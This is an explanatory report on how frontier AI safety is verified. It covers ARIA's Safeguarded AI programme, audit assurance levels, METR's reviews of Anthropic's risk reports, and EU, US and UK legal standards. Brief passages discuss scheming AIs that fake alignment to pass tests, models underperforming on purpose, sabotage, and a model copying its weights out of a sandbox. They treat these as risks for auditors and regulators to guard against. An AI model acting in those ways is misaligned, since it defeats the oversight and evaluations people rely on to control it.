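In 2024 hardly anyone could write proofs on the scale that the proposal requires. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to write most of these proofs. To limit the danger, they suggested training a specialised system on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker. The system could add to a library of proved facts but would never act in the outside world.

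Critics thought this help would come too late. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physical and biological models, so the critics saw no reason why AI at the level of a human expert would transform the field. They expected major help only from AI far beyond human ability, and by then the dangers would have arrived. Omohundro, one of the 17, argued that AI systems would soon produce designs with verified proofs "rapidly and cheaply", and that people should prepare by making the hardware under AI systems provably secure.

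Omohundro was right about writing proofs. General-purpose AI models wrote the 2026 proofs about Signal and open-source libraries in weeks. The critics had conceded that AI would probably help with proofs, and their doubts about modelling have held up better. AI models still often misdescribe real programs whose code they can read, and epidemics and elections have no code to read.

Cheaper proofs strengthen one of the proposal's economic arguments. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, which tempts developers to skimp on testing. A good specification and a good world model can serve many systems, so once someone has paid for them, each later system should cost less to verify.

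### ARIA changes course

ARIA published the original thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. According to Ammann, who later became the programme's director, the plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's proposals before they take effect, as the monitor in the grid example does on a very small scale.

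Researchers in the first of the programme's three strands would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Those in the second would develop machine-learning systems that could use the tools, and those in the third would apply the results to real problems.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the second strand. Dalrymple explains why in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025). For a year, each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. General-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay a specialised team to develop. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop, and they did. The £18 million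 set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

Ammann adds that the programme's wider change of direction had a political reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. AI progress made one strand unnecessary, and the lack of political agreement weakened the case for the original goal. Neither reason concerns the computing needed for a proof, and ARIA did not change direction because a gatekeeper for a frontier model had failed a test.

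The tools have become more ambitious. Ammann argues that existing proof software suits people who work on one file at a time, and wants a system that lets many AI agents work in parallel. Each agent would have its own copy of a shared library, and the library would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Another part of the programme studies how groups with different interests could agree on which risks are acceptable, a question that can't be settled by proof.

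Some trust in AI remains necessary. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the claim, from the programme's 2026 call for proposals in cybersecurity, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is largely true of machine-checked proofs. But Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, because the answer still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

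### Firewalls before power grids

When ARIA announced the change, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic to let through. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. So the grid still has a place in the programme, but the first proof would cover a firewall that protects its connections rather than an AI that balances it.

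In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple says speed is one reason for starting with software. He expects AI to change society sooner than he once did, and researchers can find out much faster whether a program works than whether a power grid does. Ammann adds that AI is making cyberattacks easier, and that HACMS had already shown that verified software is a workable defence.

Software also suits this approach because it almost entirely avoids the objections about biology, society and starting conditions. A firewall's world model, for example, consists mostly of a processor and the messages that may arrive, and engineers can describe both exactly. The specification can be short, and the proof can cover every message without predicting who sends it.

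In 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for projects that use AI and formal methods in cybersecurity, with a deadline of 1 July, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. One funded project, Keystone, involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone's aim as verified software for serving language models, meaning the programs that receive users' queries and run the model on them. Many customers' queries can share one graphics processor, and a fault in this software could expose one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down. A proof, like a sandbox, would not cover what the model tells customers.

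Other researchers have also turned to the systems around the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. According to the agenda, AI coding agents should make verification practical for many more components, but this cannot remove every risk. A 2026 RAND report, summarised in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

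The original hope remains distant for frontier models. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, an international agenda for AI safety research, held that methods of this kind cannot yet give strong assurances about them. Verification remains on the agenda, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives it its own section, alongside specification and design.

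Safeguarded AI runs until the end of 2027. As the tools improve, Ammann plans to move from software to hardware, and then to physical systems in energy, transport and medicine. In May 2026 the programme still had money to allocate for applications, and Ammann had not decided whether to open another call in 2027.

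## What auditors of frontier developers sign, and what it costs

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so outside evaluators sign weaker statements. They examine part of the evidence and word their conclusions to show how confident they are. Financial auditors have long worked this way, and auditors of AI developers have borrowed many of their terms.

### Sampling and materiality in accounting

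The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets rules for checking statements other than past accounts, such as a company's emissions report. It distinguishes two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk remains that the auditor approves a statement with a material error, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the statement.

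For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk. The conclusion is negative in form, stating that the auditor found nothing to suggest a material error. Because that statement could be true after very little work, IAASB requires the auditor to do enough to meaningfully increase readers' confidence.

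Even for reasonable assurance, auditors rarely check everything. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, allows auditors to accept some uncertainty after weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm would be too great, they must examine everything, but the PCAOB considers this seldom necessary.

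Suppose an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 invoices and finds that they overstate the amounts by $3,000 in total. Since the sample is a twentieth of the invoices, the auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000. If the auditor can tolerate at most $50,000 of error in that account, the account fails. Small samples can also be enough to check procedures. If all 60 payments in a random sample were correctly approved, the auditor can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all payments lack correct approval.

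Sampling works in financial audits partly because accountants know where the largest errors could be. They examine every item that could exceed the tolerable error by itself, and sample only the rest. An auditor of a language model would have to examine every conversation that could lead to a catastrophe, and nobody can list those. Errors in accounts can also be added up in dollars, but there is no common unit for comparing a thousand slightly wrong answers with one usable recipe for a weapon.

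A sample also cannot reveal items missing from the list it is drawn from. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that has not recorded some of its purchases. Checking more of the recorded purchases would never expose the missing ones, so the auditor looks at later payments instead. At an AI developer, the missing item could be a training run or an internal model that nobody mentioned.

### Four levels for frontier AI

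*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Like the Common Criteria levels, they grade how thoroughly an auditor has checked, so an auditor at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

The group wants auditors to assess whole companies because a correct finding about one model can mislead. A developer may run a riskier model internally, or change a filter the day after the audit. Its public service may be secure while thieves can reach the model's weights. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a program combines many harmless-looking requests into one harmful task.

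| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Estimated price | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with some filters switched off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
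| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights, training data, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the prices very uncertain, and for the last two dates they assume that large investments begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

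At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, briefly attack the safeguards, read documents and interview key staff. They can find abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would miss abilities that only a skilled tester could elicit and, because they take most of the company's statements on trust, deliberate concealment. An example conclusion is that in three weeks "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". It is worded negatively, as limited assurance conclusions are.

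Auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. These checks can expose careless work and cherry-picked results. In the example conclusion, the auditors state that they reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

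An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. Auditors at this level use compute accounting, which compares the computing a company could have done with the work it reports. Suppose its chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, and the disclosed training runs and services account for 80. The auditor then asks what happened to the other 20. The example conclusion is that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Auditors could still miss a sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring. Someone other than the company must pay them.

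AAL-4 is meant for situations where nobody trusts the company, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistle-blowers and take chips apart to look for tampering. They could confirm that a company kept to agreed restrictions even if it had tried to evade them. An entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat these checks.

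Formal verification appears only at this top level, and only for the record-keeping tools. These tools use cryptography to document which data and computing went into which model, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. Proving that they work correctly is realistic because they are ordinary software. Even with a perfect training record, a model can still give harmful answers. Brundage and colleagues don't ask for a proof of the model's behaviour at any level, and they accept that no method of verification gives absolute guarantees.

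These audits cost little compared with formal software certification. At the $10,000 per line that the seL4 team cited for EAL6, the $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would cover 100 lines of code. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much they take on trust.

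### Safety cases as the claims under audit

Auditors need a statement to check. For a frontier model, this can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Auditors verify most or all parts of the company's safety cases at AAL-2, and every material part at AAL-3.

Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means the models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report.

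In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of it came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

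METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if this had been the only evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic could not safely reuse the argument for its next model, because the evidence in it was inadequate even though the conclusion was right.

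Much of the February evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, the main question was how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described the research in its public risk report as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

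METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but understated how close that estimate was to two. In accounting terms, METR's objection was about materiality, because 1.97 is barely less than two, but a reader who saw only the public wording could have imagined a factor of 1.3.

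The wording also mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

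METR also made its own estimate without starting from a claim by Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The table shows what METR signed in each case.

| Date | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Agrees with the claim but finds the report's evidence inadequate | The agreement depends on evidence from outside the report |
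| November 2026 | AI speeds up research, but not yet by a factor of 2 | The risk from the July models was low, but they had plausibly crossed the warning threshold | Part of the evidence is private |
| November 2026 | None, since METR made its own estimate | Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

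The third conclusion compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR team supported it. METR added that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with substantial uncertainty.

METR's two positive opinions on risk look more like reasonable assurance than limited assurance, because METR states that the risk is low, not just that it found no problem. But an accountant who gives reasonable assurance works with a tolerable error in dollars. METR attaches no such figure to "low" or "very low", so two readers can agree with METR and have quite different risks in mind.

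### What the redactions removed

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

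According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The PCAOB has a rule for a similar problem. If an auditor cannot examine some of the sampled invoices, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, the auditor counts them all as wrong. If the account still passes, the auditor can leave them unexamined. Otherwise, the auditor should look for other evidence and consider what the missing paperwork suggests about the company.

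A reader can test METR's estimate in a similar way by giving the redacted evidence no weight. That leaves Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, as the main public evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

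When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that progress has sped up, but readers have to trust METR on whether the factor is closer to 1.4 or 2.

### Assessors inside the companies

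METR's arrangement with Anthropic has since become more formal. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

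In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

This goes further than OpenAI's earlier practice, in which outsiders mainly tested particular models before release. OpenAI had supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they covered long autonomous tasks, deception, attempts to escape oversight, planning laboratory work, and hacking. An assessor who stays at the company can also examine models it never releases and decisions that model tests would not reveal, if the scope includes them.

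The agreed scope still separates the arrangement from AAL-3, where auditors can examine any area that concerns them. A delay could also matter, because if a company improves its models twice as fast as before, they advance as much in the three months after an assessment as they once did in six.

Some of the assessors also helped define what a good audit is. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from Apollo, METR and Transluce. Their experience probably made the levels more practical, but they also have an interest in companies paying for more audits.

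### Money, computing, time or access

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. This is just over half a person-year, which would cost about $265,000 at an assumed $500,000 per person-year, less than the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which fits the AAL-3 rule on independence, but it accepted free model tokens.

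Computing power does not seem to have limited METR either. It used the tokens mostly to analyse data, and none of its published caveats concerns a calculation it lacked the computing power to run. A larger budget would have paid for more staff and interviews but would not have restored the redacted evidence.

Time has been a more serious limit in the past. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results could have understated the models' abilities. It also said that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk.

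Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected. METR saw how unreleased models had scored on benchmarks, received internal data about training, and could ask Anthropic's researchers what the figures meant, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, though it had tested such models earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and approved which non-public details METR could publish.

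The November assessment therefore doesn't match any single level. METR's access to the company was close to AAL-2, since it had months of internal data and interviews. But it did not test the latest models, which auditors do even at AAL-1. For outside readers, the most important limit was on what METR could publish. It had to redact some of the evidence it saw, and an auditor with a hundred times the computing power would have had to redact the same evidence.

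Part of the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of measurement, not from limited access. METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks" because those are the tasks a benchmark can score. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR put the company's progress at about twice the old rate. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days and then wait just as long as before for the training run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

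### The case for demanding more

Some researchers hope that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI. One proposed standard is a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. Others doubt that this will happen, and one puts the chance below 20% if a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the top human experts.

The first obstacle is security. The company would have to protect the model's weights against the most capable governments, and few people expect any company to manage this in time. The second is scheming, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. A schemer would try to pass every test, so good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI isn't scheming. Even if all the available evidence looked favourable and reduced the probability of scheming to 3%, the company would still need to reduce the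 risk by another factor of 12 to reach 0.25%, for example by showing that its safeguards would contain a schemer.

AI could help with the research. The sceptic's optimistic estimate is that earlier AI systems could add the equivalent of six years of safety research, but five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would first need to show they were not sabotaging the work. Even a responsible company that failed to make its case might decide that continuing was safer than pausing, because a pause could last for years and leave the lead to less careful rivals.

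Engineers who study highly dependable systems reach a similar conclusion from experience with aircraft and nuclear plants. A report from the research institute SRI International, revised in June 2025, argues that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, as Littlewood and Strigini did in 1993. From this point of view, METR's work is useful but cannot support the decision that matters most. An auditor who writes "low" has not shown that the risk is below 0.25%, and more tests of the same kind would not show it.

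### The case for checking again

Others argue that a modest check is worth having if the auditor is independent and repeats it. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other industries, but consider it better than letting companies assess themselves. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want some checks to run continuously. METR similarly designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each release.

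Repetition can make up for a weak check. If each review has an even chance of catching a particular misstatement, four independent reviews have a 94% chance of catching it. But the reviews are not independent if they all have the same blind spot. If the auditor can look only at what the company mentions, repeated reviews will never find a model the company leaves out.

METR's reviews support this argument. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for ignoring that AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR estimated that the pace of research had doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. It also found a miscounted survey answer and a public statement that gave a weaker impression than the private one. METR could do all this without proof because it had access to the evidence and was free to disagree.

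The results also changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If even they were surprised, people outside the field had little chance of working out the acceleration from public information.

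The same reviews illustrate the sceptics' concerns. METR's finding about the July models came 16 weeks after the date it concerned, and at the new pace a company makes as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation. After its 2025 review, it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous model would be much harder to assess than one that invited METR in.

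The harm from a late finding depends on the claim. In November, Anthropic could correct an understated speed-up with little obvious harm. If the claim that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe had been wrong, a catastrophe might have happened before METR could publish a correction.

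## What laws and standards ask for

METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. A law can force a company to produce evidence and can also set how strong that evidence must be. The main laws on advanced AI set this standard with words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and none of them requires a sound guarantee.

| Text | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 | What sets the standard |
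|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | An "appropriate level" of robustness, "as resilient as possible" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Evaluation "reflecting the state of the art" |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Evaluations "at least state-of-the-art" and risks the company can justify as acceptable |
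| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | In force since January 2026 | The company's own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 | The company's own published framework |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act counts a system as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure for robustness and no method for measuring it, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

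Other parts of the Act suggest that "as resilient as possible" does not oblige a provider to prove robustness wherever a proof is possible, although the phrase could be read that way literally. Article 15 itself lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. Suppose a bank decides that an irrelevant change to a loan application, such as a different spelling of a street name, may alter the decision in at most 1% of cases. By the 3/n rule, 300 random applications with no altered decision would show this with 95% confidence. A regulator could object that 1% is too high, but would find it harder to object to the use of tests instead of a proof.

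*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the matching ones for general-purpose models. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed several key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems inside regulated products, *Article 15* of the EU AI Act now applies from 2 August 2028.

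Technical standards should eventually give "appropriate" a more exact meaning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft harmonised standards in several areas, including robustness. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 still in development. The quality management standard is finished, but the risk management standard is still a draft.

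### A standard for formal methods

An international standard for proving robustness already exists. ISO/IEC 24029-2, which appeared in August 2023, covers how to "select, apply and manage formal methods" for neural networks, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023). The user first fixes a domain, the bounded set of inputs for which a property must hold. The standard then distinguishes four kinds of property:

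- Stability means that the output stays the same, or nearly so, across the domain. Local robustness is an example.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output can vary when the input does.
- Relevance concerns which parts of the input drive the output.
- Reachability applies to networks that make a series of decisions, and concerns which states the whole system can get into.

The standard describes a method and sets no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and prove robustness over very different domains.

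None of the laws in the table names this standard. In the EU, it would create a presumption of compliance only if it became a harmonised standard under the AI Act, with a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract. Otherwise it is a voluntary aid for a company that has already decided to prove something, just as the aviation rules let developers use proofs without requiring them.

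### The most capable models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Adversarial testing is the only method the article names, and it is a partial check.

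These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

Until a harmonised standard exists, companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote at the European Commission's request. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

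The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the most detailed rules on evidence of any text in the table. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can give the estimate as a range of percentages or as a word such as "moderate". The chapter's examples of suitable evaluations include question sets, benchmarks, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, but not formal proof.

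Each company sets its own tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and justifies them. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities and for safeguards that someone might get around. It is hard to see how a company would add a margin to a rating like "moderate", so this requirement has more force for companies that choose to use numbers.

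The chapter lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as the sixth of eight examples of safety mitigations, alongside filtering the training data and limiting who can use a model. A signatory can therefore offer such a guarantee or choose other mitigations.

### Twenty business days

Under an appendix to the chapter, evaluation teams must receive "adequate compute budgets", with enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need adequate staff, and engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Suitable evaluators might have a doctorate, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years of relevant work experience. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. METR spent eleven weeks, or 55 business days, on its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

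In twenty business days, or four weeks, 100 copies of a model answering test questions around the clock at ten seconds per answer would produce about 24 million answers. If none is harmful, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one harmful answer in eight million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that bound would still allow about 300 harmful answers a day. The bound holds only if the test questions resemble real ones, and someone also has to judge all 24 million answers.

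Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, time and computing power. A company can skip this step if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks. The company can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

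After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators therefore have stronger rights than when they depended on a developer's goodwill, although the company still publishes the criteria for choosing them.

The appendix doesn't specify an amount of computing, so a lot depends on the EU's AI Office, which judges what is "adequate". The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, and recommended a safety unit of 100 people. With 15 companies, the unit would have fewer than seven people per company to cover every systemic risk. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for one question at one company.

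A standard based on the state of the art can become stricter without a new law. The chapter already calls for sandboxes, or something equally effective, to stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer. Now that AI can write proofs about compiled software in weeks, verifying a sandbox could become normal practice. A signatory that only tested its sandbox might then fall short of the Code.

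### California and New York

California's SB 53 mainly regulates what companies disclose. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

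California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require developers to hire any, and it sets no minimum amount of testing and no level of risk that would bar a release. A developer must carry out whatever verification its own framework promises, whether that is a proof or a set of benchmarks. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

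New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but they will not have to prove anything about a model before releasing it.

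### When may a company refuse to pay?

British safety law is more definite about cost. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, which engineers usually express as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a measure can be compulsory even if its cost exceeds its benefit. This test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed.

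The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, says that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. There is no fixed ratio for cases between these extremes, though the regulator's guidance mentions costs of about twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. Employers cannot use a lack of money as a defence, because their finances are not taken into account.

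The rule governs safety measures such as roof supports, which reduce risk directly. A proof reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, by repairing a fault or keeping the system out of use. An assessor could still value a check by the harm that acting on its result would prevent. Suppose a proof attempt costs £2 million and has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, and the fault would have a 5% chance of killing ten people. The check would save 0.05 lives on average, which is worth £100,000 at £2 million per life. The company could refuse even if it had to spend up to ten times that benefit. If the fault could kill 1,000 people, the check would be worth £10 million and the company would have to pay for it.

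The problem with the 10% and the 5% is that a company that has not made the check may have little idea how likely a fault is. A low guess would then excuse it from the work that could correct the guess. The 1974 Act limits this problem by placing the burden of proof on the accused, who must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Designers and makers of equipment for use at work must also do whatever testing is necessary to meet their safety duty, so the duty determines how much they test. If a law applied the same approach to frontier models, a developer that skipped a check would have to show why the check was not worth its cost.

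### NIST's theorem about guardrails

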